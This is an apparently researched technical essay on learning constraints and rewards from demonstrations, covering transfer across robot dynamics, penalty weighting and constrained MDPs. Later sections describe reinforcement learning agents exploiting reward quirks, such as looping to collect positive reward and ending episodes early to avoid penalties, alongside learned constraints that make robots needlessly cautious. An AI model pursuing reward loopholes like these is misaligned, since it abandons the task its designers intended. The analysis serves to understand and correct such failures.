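A constraint learned from a more agile demonstrator is harmless if the robot plans with its own dynamics. To avoid being within 0.5 m of the pond at 2 m/s, a robot with weak brakes has to start braking much earlier, so it behaves as if it had been told only about the pond. But the constraint is dangerous if the robot uses it only as an alarm and starts braking at the edge of the forbidden region. If the robot starts braking from 2 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the pond, it enters the water at about 1.7 m/s.

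Qadri and colleagues treat the middle row differently, arguing that when the demonstrator is only moderately agile, a less agile robot will avoid states in which it could have stayed safe. That doesn't follow in their setting, because the less agile machine's tube contains the more agile machine's. Any policy that keeps the less agile robot out of the pond also keeps it out of its own tube, and therefore out of the demonstrator's smaller one, so the inherited constraint doesn't rule out any state the robot could have safely visited.

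When neither machine is better at everything, a penalty learned from either one can make the other overcautious. For example, a robot with weak brakes and sharp steering may be able to swerve clear of a wall from a position where a demonstrator with strong brakes and poor steering would crash.

In the last row, the inherited constraint halves the robot's speed limit at every distance from the pond. Under the constraint, the robot takes 2 seconds to stop at the water's edge from 2 m away. With its own brakes, it could travel at 2 m/s for 1.5 m and then brake to a stop, which takes 1.25 seconds in total. If each second subtracts 1 point, the task loss is 0.75 points per approach.

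The same constraint can also make a job impossible. Suppose a ramp releases the robot at 2 m/s, 1.5 m from the pond. The robot could stop with a metre to spare, but the constraint forbids its starting state, so no policy satisfies the constraint. Replacing the constraint with a penalty makes the job possible, but it penalizes the robot for a safe approach, and a large enough penalty would make the robot stay at home instead of doing the job.

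### Separating the rule from the machine

Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations on machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This amounts to taking the lowest penalty in each state. With the two carts, the forbidden distance at 2 m/s falls from 2 m to 0.5 m. Adding a cart that brakes at 8 m/s² would reduce it to 0.25 m. The shared forbidden region approaches the pond itself only if some of the machines are very agile, or if each can escape from states where the others can't.

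They offer this as future work and did not test it. A single learner's error can remove a real constraint. If each of five learners independently has a 10% chance of missing a particular part of the pond, there is a 41% chance that at least one misses it, and the intersection then does not forbid it. False constraints also become rarer, because every learner must make the same mistake for one to remain. If each learner has a 50% chance of wrongly forbidding a safe spot, all five do so only about 3% of the time.

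They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the learner sees only the cart's position and not its speed, a driver who sometimes creeps up to the water shows that every position outside the pond is allowed. This needs demonstrations that go close to the pond, and the new machine must be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour on those features. A constraint on position alone also couldn't represent a real speed limit near the water.

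Another approach is to prepare for dynamics that differ from the learner's model. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its method trains the policy against an opponent that represents errors in the dynamics, then adjusts the constraint until the resulting policies match the demonstrations.

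If a simulated cart brakes at 4 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 1 m/s², training against an opponent that can remove up to 3 m/s² of braking would teach the policy to keep the necessary 2 m. If the real brakes are as good as the simulated ones, keeping that distance adds the same 0.75 seconds to each approach as before. The designer therefore still has to decide how large a mismatch to prepare for.

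A similar idea appeared earlier in work on inferring rewards. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved an upper limit on how much performance a learner loses when its dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. The limit depends on the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and demonstrator's transition probabilities. If an action leads onto the grass 5% of the time for the demonstrator and 15% for the learner, and otherwise keeps both on the road, that sum is 0.2 (0.1 for the grass plus 0.1 for the road). Their robust algorithm performed more stably than the standard one when the dynamics differed.

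### When a learned reward transfers

One reason to infer a reward instead of a forbidden region is that a reward is supposed to describe the task independently of the machine. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that transfer to new dynamics and new limits requires recovering the true reward up to a constant. They also showed that this recovery is harder when the demonstrator is at the limit of a constraint.

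To adapt their example, suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 may use the garden on at most 75% of trips. Without the limit, an advantage of 2 points would lead them to use it on 88% of trips, so with the limit they use it on exactly 75%. They would do the same for any advantage above about 1.1, so we can't tell from their trips whether the advantage is 2 points or 20.

Their experiment on a 36-cell grid tested the effect of ignoring such limits. The agent could spend only a small share of its time in each of two regions. They measured losses in a score that combines reward with a bonus for randomness. When the learner ignored the limits, the reward it learned led to a loss of only 0.01 while the limits applied, but 0.59 once the experimenters lifted them. When a learner with the same features accounted for the limits, the loss was less than 0.002 in both cases. A good score under the original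 limits therefore did not show that the reward would transfer.

Demonstrations on a second machine can narrow the choice of rewards. Many rewards fit one machine's demonstrations equally well, but which ones fit depends on the machine's dynamics. If the demonstrator's policies are fully known, two machines are enough when the only rewards that fit both sets of demonstrations are the true reward and versions of it shifted by a constant.

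Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition isn't enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, a demonstrator wants to be in one of two states, but its actions don't affect the state on one machine and barely affect it on the other. The demonstrator acts almost at random on both, so the true reward with its sign reversed fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true reward. On a new machine where actions matter, the reversed reward makes the agent seek the state the demonstrator wanted to avoid.

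They measure the difference between two machines by an angle θ between the families of rewards. Two lines that cross at a narrow angle stay close together for a long way, so a small error in either makes the crossing point very uncertain. For any new dynamics, the resulting guarantee is

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where ε̂ limits how far each demonstrator is from optimal under the learned reward, ε limits how far the new policy is from optimal under the true reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. The factor 1/sin²(θ/2) is 4 for an angle of 60° but about 132 for an angle of 10°.

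The other constants in the bound can be very large. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a weight of 1 on the usual bonus for randomness, one factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of machines than for predicting an actual loss. The bound also gets worse as demonstrators become less random.

With demonstrations on only one machine, they guarantee transfer only to machines with similar dynamics. One part of their bound shrinks as the learner collects more data, but another depends only on how different the machines are. In a test on a grid, they learned a reward from one demonstrator in a north wind and another in an east wind, then used it in a south wind and in still air with the controls rearranged. The learned reward transferred better when the winds were stronger, which made the two demonstrators' dynamics more different.

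### Choosing what to demonstrate, and what remains wrong

A designer who has demonstrations from one environment usually estimates the reward first, then uses it in a new environment as if it were correct. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with solving for the reward and the new environment's values together. In the two-step method, an error in the equation for the original environment passes directly into the new one. Solving both together cancels this effect to first order, so an error of 0.1 has a direct effect on the order of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Other sampling errors remain in both methods. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

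The joint method needs data from the original environment that cover the situations the new policy will encounter. It also fixes the average reward in each state in advance, in order to select one reward from the many that fit the demonstrations. If those averages are wrong, both methods approach the same wrong answer as the amount of data grows.

When new demonstrations are possible, the learner can request them under the most informative dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first request demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn. Once the reward estimate is reliable enough, they request each new demonstration under the dynamics where the best policy depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that after the initial phase, the worst loss across the available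 dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to the total number of demonstrations, however many sets of dynamics there are.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the initial phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that no place within reach is better than the others. Random behaviour is therefore informative only when the demonstrator has real choices, and the demonstrator in the two-state example had none.

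Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 sets of dynamics not used in training. After 100 demonstrations from a varied training set, the worst loss was 0.126 with active selection, 0.196 when cycling through the training set, and 0.244 with one fixed set of dynamics. Active selection reduced the loss but could not eliminate it. Their theorem for unseen dynamics includes a bias from any part of the reward that none of the training dynamics reveal. For example, if no available cart can reach the canal, no number of demonstrations will show whether the owner minds the robot going there.

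Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator add a separate bias. Villin and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose behaviour fits a slightly different reward from the true one, perhaps because the demonstrator misunderstands the task or the learner assumes the wrong β. They prove that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator performs, apart from the usual sampling error and any bias from uncovered dynamics. More demonstrations don't remove this bias, because they bring the learner closer to the reward that fits the mistaken behaviour. For a wrong β, their upper bound on the bias grows with the square of the relative error, so an error of 50% allows 25 times as much bias as an error of 10%. They prove this only for small mistakes and give no comparable guarantee for a demonstrator who is badly wrong about the task.

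## Adding the penalty to the task reward

Once a learner has inferred a penalty, the designer has to decide how the agent will use it. The agent can multiply the penalty by a fixed weight and subtract it from the task reward. It can use the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight λ until the expected penalty meets a set limit. Or it can treat anything with a high enough inferred penalty as forbidden, regardless of its reward.

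All of these can produce the same behaviour on the demonstrated job. Suppose the delivery robot's learner inferred a cost of 1 for the garden and 0 for everything else. The robot takes the road under a fixed weight of 3, under an adjusted weight with a budget of zero, and under a ban on any positive cost. The table shows what it does under each after a change.

| Change | Fixed weight of 3 | Adjusted weight, budget of zero | Hard prohibition |
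|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards double | Garden | Road | Road |
| The learner also gives the road a cost of 0.05 | Road | Stay home | Stay home |
| Every option breaks the limit | Deliver anyway | Give up the delivery | No permitted option |

When the rewards double, the garden earns 20 and the road 16, so a penalty of 3 still leaves the garden ahead by 1. The Lagrangian method raises λ past 4, which puts the robot back on the road. The prohibition doesn't depend on the rewards.

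The small error in the second row does the least harm under the fixed weight. The road should have a cost of zero, and at a weight of 3 the error lowers the road's score by only 0.15. With a budget of zero, however, even the road is over the limit, so λ keeps rising, and the robot stays at home once λ passes 160. The prohibition keeps the robot at home immediately. A designer can allow for such errors by forbidding only costs above 0.1, which rules out the garden but still allows the road. Raising the budget to 0.1 works less well, because the road uses only half of it and the best policy uses the rest by taking the garden on about 5% of trips.

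The stricter methods do better when the learner underestimates a cost. If it gives the garden a cost of 0.6 instead of 1, the fixed penalty falls to 1.8 and the robot goes through the garden. The robot still stays out under the prohibition or under an adjusted weight with a budget of zero.

For the last row, suppose the owner moves the robot's charging station into the garden. Waiting there now has a penalty of 1. Delivering earns 10 but has a penalty of 2, because the robot has to cross another flower bed. With a fixed weight of 3, delivering scores 4 and waiting scores −3, so the robot delivers. With an adjusted weight, the robot stops delivering once λ passes 10, but λ keeps rising without limit because even waiting exceeds the budget. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason: for any policy that breaks a constraint, a larger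 λ always makes the Lagrangian worse.

Under a prohibition, the robot has no permitted option and needs a separate rule, such as stopping and asking. One way to program a prohibition is to record the remaining budget as part of the state and give a reward of minus infinity once the agent has overspent. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this method to Sootla and colleagues. It aims to keep the agent within the budget on every run, not only on average. But if every option overspends, they all score minus infinity and the reward can't rank them. The 2026 paper instead uses a difference of potentials that depends on the budget, which keeps the scores finite and limits the total violation but doesn't rule it out.

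### A fixed correction on a new job

Yue and colleagues compare two kinds of learner. One learns a *reward correction*, which is added to the task reward at a fixed weight, and the other learns a cost to use as a constraint. In their example, a forbidden route has a task reward of 2 and a permitted route has a reward of 1, but the demonstrator takes the permitted route. The reward-correction learner therefore adds −(1 + x) to the forbidden route's reward, where x is any positive number. This lowers the reward to 1 − x, which is less than 1, so the agent takes the permitted route, as the demonstrator did.

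In a new setting, the forbidden route gives a reward of 2 + x and the permitted one gives 1 − x. The reward gap has grown to 1 + 2x, but the penalty gap is still 1 + x, so the forbidden route scores higher, at 1 against 1 − x. If x is 0.1, changing the rewards from 2 and 1 to just 2.1 and 0.9 is enough to cause this. The second learner would have recorded that the unsafe place is off limits, which no change in reward can offset.

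Yue and colleagues also work through the problem on a grid of ten squares with γ = 0.7. The goal is worth 10, and the correction subtracts 3 from the reward at the one forbidden square. At the square before it, going straight on is worth 1.9 and the detour is worth 2.401, so the agent takes the detour. In the new grid, the goal is worth 20 and the agent sometimes moves at random in four of the squares. Going straight on is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.046, so the agent goes through the forbidden square. Doubling the goal's value alone would have caused this change, since the detour would be worth only 4.802 without the random moves.

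The guarantee for hard constraints covers only actions that would earn more reward than the demonstrator's in both the old setting and the new one, so it does not cover a forbidden action that would earn more only in the new setting.

Yue and colleagues then tested both learners on four grids of 49 squares and on new versions of them. The new versions raised the share of random moves from 5% to 10% and the value of the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively. The correction learned faster in the original grids, but in the new grids it produced policies that entered forbidden squares. Policies that used the inferred cost as a constraint stopped entering them and earned about as much as the demonstrator.

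The main test changed the rewards and the randomness together, so it can't separate their effects. A smaller test changed only the goal's value in one of the grids, with a soft budget of 0.015. The correction was safe at goal values of 1, 1.2 and 1.4, but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The inferred cost was safe at all six. The robot's penalty of 3 has a similar margin. It fails once all task rewards have risen by more than 50%, because the gap between the garden and the road is then more than 3.

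In a simulated running robot, the correction stopped keeping the robot out of the blocked area after a much smaller change: the new environment raised rewards by only 10% and added noise to the robot's sensors. The inferred constraint did better. This result comes from three runs, and the sensor noise may explain part of it.

A soft constraint can also fail after a change in dynamics if the inferred cost is slightly too low. In an example from Yue and colleagues, simplified here by ignoring discounting, entering a square has a true cost of 1 and an inferred cost of 0.85, and the budget is 0.8. Both costs exceed the budget, so the agent avoids the square. In a new environment, the move onto the square succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, still over the budget, but the inferred expected cost is 0.765, so the agent tries to enter the square.

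### The cost of learning a constraint

Learning a constraint appears to need more data. Yue and colleagues consider a learner that can query any state and action and receive a sample of the next state and of the demonstrator's choice. They give upper limits on how many queries each method needs to estimate, to within ε, the whole set of corrections or costs that fit the demonstrator. With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithms, these are

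reward correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

constraint: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The second limit has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 at γ = 0.7 and 100 at γ = 0.9.

The learner uses the extra queries to find out which actions would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's, because the constraint has to forbid those actions. σ therefore grows as the smallest nonzero difference in reward between an available action and the demonstrator's choice shrinks, since the learner needs more precise estimates to tell whether the demonstrator passed up a better action or avoided a worse one.

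Both formulas are upper limits, so they don't prove that learning a constraint always takes more data than learning a correction. But the experiments also suggest that it does, because the correction was learned faster in the original environments.

### When inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learner doesn't need a separate weight at all. Constraint inference, in the form Kim and colleagues gave it, solves

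max over c, max over λ, min over π: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner looks for a cost and a weight that make the demonstrator look as good as possible against the best alternative policy. The simpler version leaves out λ:

max over c, min over π: J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

In the first part of their theorem, they prove that the two problems have the same value if the learner may multiply any cost it considers by any non-negative number. The first problem's value is at least the second's, because setting λ = 1 turns the first problem into the second. It is also at most the second's, because for any c and λ in the first problem, λc is itself an allowed cost in the second.

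For the delivery robot, a garden cost of 1 with a weight λ of 3 is the same as an unweighted penalty of 3. The weight matters if the learner uses a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, as Anwar and colleagues' does. Without λ, the largest penalty it could put on the garden is 1, which is too small to keep the robot out.

The second part shows that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solves the same problem when rewards and costs are weighted sums of fixed features, with no restriction on the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the order in which the policy and the cost are chosen, looking for a policy that does well even under the cost that is worst for it. The order makes no difference here, by Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem applies because the objective is linear in both the feature weights and the policy's expected feature totals, and because the set of possible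 totals is closed, bounded, and convex.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the simpler method with an existing implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. The basic version of the simpler method broke the constraint less often and usually earned higher rewards, though not always by a statistically significant amount. An improved version did significantly better on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations. Most of the improvement came from replacing a hard limit on the cost with a term that pulls the cost towards zero in states the demonstrator visited.

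The results were less clear for individual robots. On three of the five, at least one version of the simpler method earned clearly more reward with a similar rate of violations. On the other two, the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, and when Hugessen and colleagues retrained the older method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with constraint inference, but not that it is always better.

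### Whether the two papers disagree

Both papers find that the simpler method trains at least as well in the original environment. Their claims about transfer appear to conflict because they describe different uses of the learned term. Yue and colleagues add the learned correction to the new reward at its old weight and find that it becomes unsafe in a new environment. Hugessen and colleagues, who say that their method loses no transferability, would turn the learned term into a constraint and find a new λ for each task.

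Re-weighting the correction would have fixed Yue and colleagues' own example. The correction is −(1 + x) and the new reward gap is 1 + 2x, so the permitted detour is worth more whenever the weight λ on the correction is above (1 + 2x)/(1 + x), which is always less than 2. In the ten-square grid, λ must be above about 1.92. With λ = 2, going straight on is worth 3.8 and the detour is worth 4.046.

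This works only if the learned term is a cost on the forbidden behaviour. A bonus of 3 for using the road would explain the robot's log just as well as a penalty of 3 on the garden. Written as a cost, that bonus is −3 on the road and 0 everywhere else, so a budget of zero allows the garden. If the designer instead sets the budget to the demonstrator's cost of −3, only the road is allowed, and the canal towpath is forbidden for no reason. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by discouraging negative costs and pulling the cost towards zero where the demonstrator went. Yue and colleagues' definition of a valid correction has no such requirement.

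A direct test would apply the same learned correction to Yue and colleagues' new grids twice, once at its old weight and once as a constraint with an adjusted weight. Neither group ran this comparison, and Hugessen and colleagues tested their learned costs only in the environments where they had learned them. The theory supports re-weighting, but their experiments don't yet show that it works on new tasks.

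### A limit that no fixed penalty can enforce

Even an accurate cost with the right weight may not be enough if the constraint is soft. If the owner allows an average of 0.5 garden visits per trip, the best policy mixes the two routes evenly and earns 9. With a fixed penalty below 2, the robot always takes the garden route and breaks the limit. Above 2, it always takes the road and earns 8. At exactly 2, the routes tie, so the robot may still take the garden route every time.

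Szepesvári explains why no better penalty exists. For any single reward, at least one of the best policies never randomises, so a reward can't make a random mix the only best policy. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who chooses at random, but only choosing at random is safe if the opponent can adapt.

The right mix can also depend on where the agent starts. In Szepesvári's example, only the first step matters. An agent that starts in the left-hand state can stay there for a reward of 0, or move right for a reward of 1, which adds −1 to a second total. An agent that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and adds 1 to the second total. The second total must not be negative on average. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, it should stay there with probability 2/3. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, that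 probability falls to 1/3. A problem without such a constraint has a policy that is best from every starting state.

These results bear on the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward can capture every goal. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that rewards which depend only on the current state and action can't express a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold.

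A strict ban on the garden avoids these problems because it doesn't call for a random mix. Designers may also prefer to avoid random behaviour because, as Szepesvári points out, it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a random decision, for example in autonomous driving. But a policy that never randomises can earn much less reward, and in large problems even finding out whether any such policy meets the constraints can be computationally intractable.

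### Changing the weight while the agent works

Another way to get the right mix is to keep adjusting λ after training. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a region between them. The best policy divides its time equally among the three. But for any fixed weights on the regions, some policy that is optimal for them ignores one of the outer regions.

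Their method makes λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of λ in a range. Once it is at work, it updates λ after each block of steps:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost in the block − budget))

where η is the step size. The robot can follow this rule with one trip per block, a budget of 0.5 and η = 1. λ starts at 0, so the first four trips go through the garden, and each raises λ by 0.5. At λ = 2 the routes tie. If the robot takes the garden, λ rises to 2.5, the next trip goes by road, and λ falls back to 2. From then on the robot alternates. It makes 52 of its first 100 trips through the garden, and the share approaches half.

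Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent meets its constraints in the long run and earns an average reward within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step's cost can differ from the budget. For the robot, this bound is 0.125 points per trip. The proof requires bounded costs, a policy that stays strictly within every budget, and blocks whose average cost is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. It also requires the updates to continue. If an engineer froze λ at 2.5, the robot would always take the road.

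A smaller step reduces the possible loss but prolongs the early violations. With η = 0.1, the robot would make its first 40 trips through the garden. A sudden change in rewards can also cause a run of violations. If every parcel became urgent, with a reward of 20 for the garden and 12 for the road, the robot would make 12 garden trips in a row at η = 1 before λ rose from 2 to 8. A limit on the long-run average allows such runs, so the method is unsuitable where a single violation is serious.

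*OSIL*, a method for learning from recordings without known rewards, also adjusts its weight automatically, but without aiming for a budget. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, give the learner a few recordings of unsafe behaviour and a large set with varying levels of safety. It infers a cost from the difference, then trains a policy to imitate the larger set while avoiding that cost. The weight on the cost is

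α = ᾱ / average of exp(cost of the recorded action − cost of the policy's action)

where ᾱ is a number the designer chooses and each cost includes expected future costs. If the policy's actions cost 1 more than the recorded ones in every starting state, α is about 2.7 times ᾱ. If they cost 1 less, it is about 0.37 times ᾱ.

Burnwal and colleagues compared this adaptive weight with a fixed α on a task in which a simulated robot circles close to a boundary. They tried five weights from 0.0001 to 0.1. The adaptive weight produced safer policies than the fixed one, but its results still depended on the choice of ᾱ. In the main experiments they used 0.01 for tasks with speed limits and 0.005 for navigation, so they still had to choose a number for each kind of task. The evidence on sensitivity comes from one task. It also concerns a trade-off between cost and imitation, so it doesn't show how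 sensitive an agent would be when it weighs the same cost against a task reward.

### Alternatives to a simple sum

The methods described so far assume the task reward is known. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) instead infer the demonstrator's total reward and split it into a task part and a remainder. The designer specifies which features may appear in the task part, such as the distance to a goal. The learner then looks for the task reward whose policy is closest to the demonstrator's and treats the remainder as the constraint.

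Suppose the delivery robot's learner infers a total reward of 7 for the garden, 8 for the road and 0 for staying at home. If the task reward must be the same for any completed delivery, setting it to 8 leaves a penalty of −1 for the garden. At that weight, the penalty would be too weak for the original job, where the task reward is 2 higher for the garden than for the road. Jang and colleagues therefore find a new weight λ for each task, as Hugessen and colleagues recommend. They set the cost limit at the highest cost in any demonstrated step, so that every demonstration remains permitted.

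The split between task and constraint depends on which features the designer chooses. If the task part could also include the length of the route, the learner might conclude that the demonstrator prefers longer walks. That preference would fully explain the choice of the road, leaving nothing for the constraint to explain.

Jang and colleagues tested their method in simulation on carrying an object on a tray without tipping it, following a wall and wiping a curved surface, with 32 demonstrations of each task. In new environments, the method broke the constraints less often than five others. Its success rate at carrying the tray reached 89.1%, and its largest lead over the next best method came with objects that were not in the demonstrations. The constraints it learned were almost uncorrelated with the task reward, while those from the other methods still contained much of the original task.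 A real robot arm that had learned with a bar-shaped object also carried a T-shaped one.

This is the best evidence here that a learned term can work as a re-weighted constraint on new tasks. It doesn't show how much the re-weighting contributed, because the comparison was between different learned terms, not different weightings of the same term.

A designer can also avoid adding the penalty to the task reward. In a 2019 study using Pac-Man, Noothigattu and colleagues trained one policy to maximise the score and another to follow limits learned from demonstrations. A separate program chose which policy to use for each move. This makes the agent easier to inspect, because an observer can see which policy is in use at any moment.

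Switching is also risky, because two sensible policies can combine badly. Suppose the delivery robot takes one step along the road under the cautious policy, then switches to the policy that considers only the task reward. Continuing by road takes three more steps, and so does turning back and crossing the garden, so the robot may turn back. It then breaks the constraint and earns 12 − 4 = 8, the same as if it had stayed on the road.

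## Penalties, constants and the end of an episode

In the delivery examples, staying at home scores 0 because the episode ends there and the robot collects no more rewards or penalties. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, reports that an ended episode is typically treated as a state with zero reward that the agent never leaves. Because the reward after the end is zero, the sign of a learned term can decide what the agent does. The agent can stop the losses from an always-negative term by ending the episode, while an always-positive term rewards it for delaying the end.

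Suppose a delivery is worth 5 and takes 30 steps, and the learner has inferred a penalty of 0.2 per step. Without discounting, the delivery scores 5 − 30 × 0.2 = −1. Switching off at once ends the episode with a score of 0, so the robot does that instead. The result is a task loss of 5 and no violation. A delivery worth 5 breaks even at 5/0.2 = 25 steps, so the robot makes shorter deliveries and abandons longer ones.

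Now suppose the learned term is a bonus of 0.2 per step and episodes can last up to 100 steps. The agent scores 5 + 6 = 11 if it delivers by the direct route, but 20 if it wanders until time runs out without delivering, and 25 if it delivers on the last step.

A constant like this matters only because the agent can choose how long an episode lasts. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't change which behavior is best, so the earlier results on transfer required the learned reward to match the true reward only up to a constant.

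### Rewards from a classifier

Most of the evidence comes from *adversarial imitation learning*, in which the agent learns only from demonstrations, with no task reward. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, and the agent's reward rises with D. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Three common reward formulas rank individual actions identically but differ in sign.

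| Reward formula | Sign | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | Always positive | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D | Always negative | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | Mixed | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the mixed formula gives negative rewards early in training. An untrained agent behaves nothing like the demonstrator, so D is low for almost everything it does. At D = 0.1, each step earns a reward of −2.2, and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating. It may then never reach the states where imitation would have earned a positive reward.

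### A loop that pays more than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show how the always-positive formula can go wrong. From state 1, the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2, it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 to the goal, while a looping agent returns from state 2 to state 1 once before reaching the goal.

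Let a be the learned reward for moving from 1 to 2, and b the reward for moving from 2 to the goal. The demonstrator never moves back, so a well-trained discriminator gives that move a D of about 0 and hence a reward of about 0. The two returns are

direct route: a + γb

loop: a + γ × 0 + γ²a + γ³b

The direct route is better when γb > γ²a + γ³b. Dividing by γ and rearranging gives

a < b(1 − γ²)/γ

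With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.02b, so the reward for the first move would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

An ideal discriminator sets D to the demonstrator's share of visits divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the agent's shares. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the demonstrator's moves and half of the looping agent's, so D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The rewards are therefore log 2 and log 3. The paper gives them in base 10, as 0.3 and 0.477, and in natural logarithms they are 0.69 and 1.10. Changing the base scales both equally, so a is 63% of b in any base and the inequality fails. In natural logarithms, the loop returns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78.

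In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this *survival bias* and the opposite tendency, to end episodes early, *termination bias*. They consider an agent that could loop forever, with a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each action the demonstrator would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can collect R and finish, or it can repeatedly step away and back for a discounted return of γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). Looping earns at least as much as finishing when γ is 0.618 or more, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

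### Agents that did well without demonstrations

Survival bias improves the score when the designer wants a long episode. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the demonstrator. The agent still earned about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. The same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, on a simulated arm that had to move to a block or push it as quickly as possible.

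Jena and colleagues found the reverse on five small grid tasks in which the agent had to reach a goal or open a door. The table gives the success rates.

| Reward | Empty room | Key and locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Goal near lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
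| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned value for the end | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Mixed | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the empty room, reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode early, so a constant penalty solved the task without any demonstrations. With four doors, opening any of them ended the episode, but only the red one counted as a success. The constant penalty scored 38% there according to the paper's table, but 25% according to its text. An agent that opened the nearest door would score 25%. In the next task, opening the blue door ended the episode whether or not the agent had opened the red one, and the constant penalty never succeeded.

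A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the demonstrator. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of diagnostic tasks for exposing the bias. In the largest study of the problem, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length, and longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. The always-positive formula did much better than the others on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared once the learner also learned a reward for the state after an episode ends. They conclude that the bias, not imitation, drove much of the learning.

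### Learning a value for the end

That correction comes from Kostrikov and colleagues. They add an extra state after the end of each episode, which repeats forever, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it in the same way as for any other state. If r_last is the reward for the final step and r_end the reward for the extra state, ending the episode is worth

r_last + γ × r_end/(1 − γ)

This helps because, if the learned reward is the same constant c everywhere, including after the episode ends, every policy has a return of c/(1 − γ), however soon it finishes. The constant therefore can't affect the agent's choice. This is potential-based shaping with a constant potential. Using the formula directly made training much less stable, so the agent instead learned the value of the extra state step by step. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

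The remedy has drawbacks. The designer has to modify the environment or wrap it, and the learner has one more reward to estimate. Jena and colleagues suspect this extra estimate slowed learning in their tests. The remedy also treats all endings alike. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0.69 in the extra state, ending the episode is worth about 69, while the choice of door affects only one step's reward. This may explain the 26% success rate with four doors. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version, which learned only from the current policy's behaviour, whereas the original also reuses older data.

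### Neutral rewards

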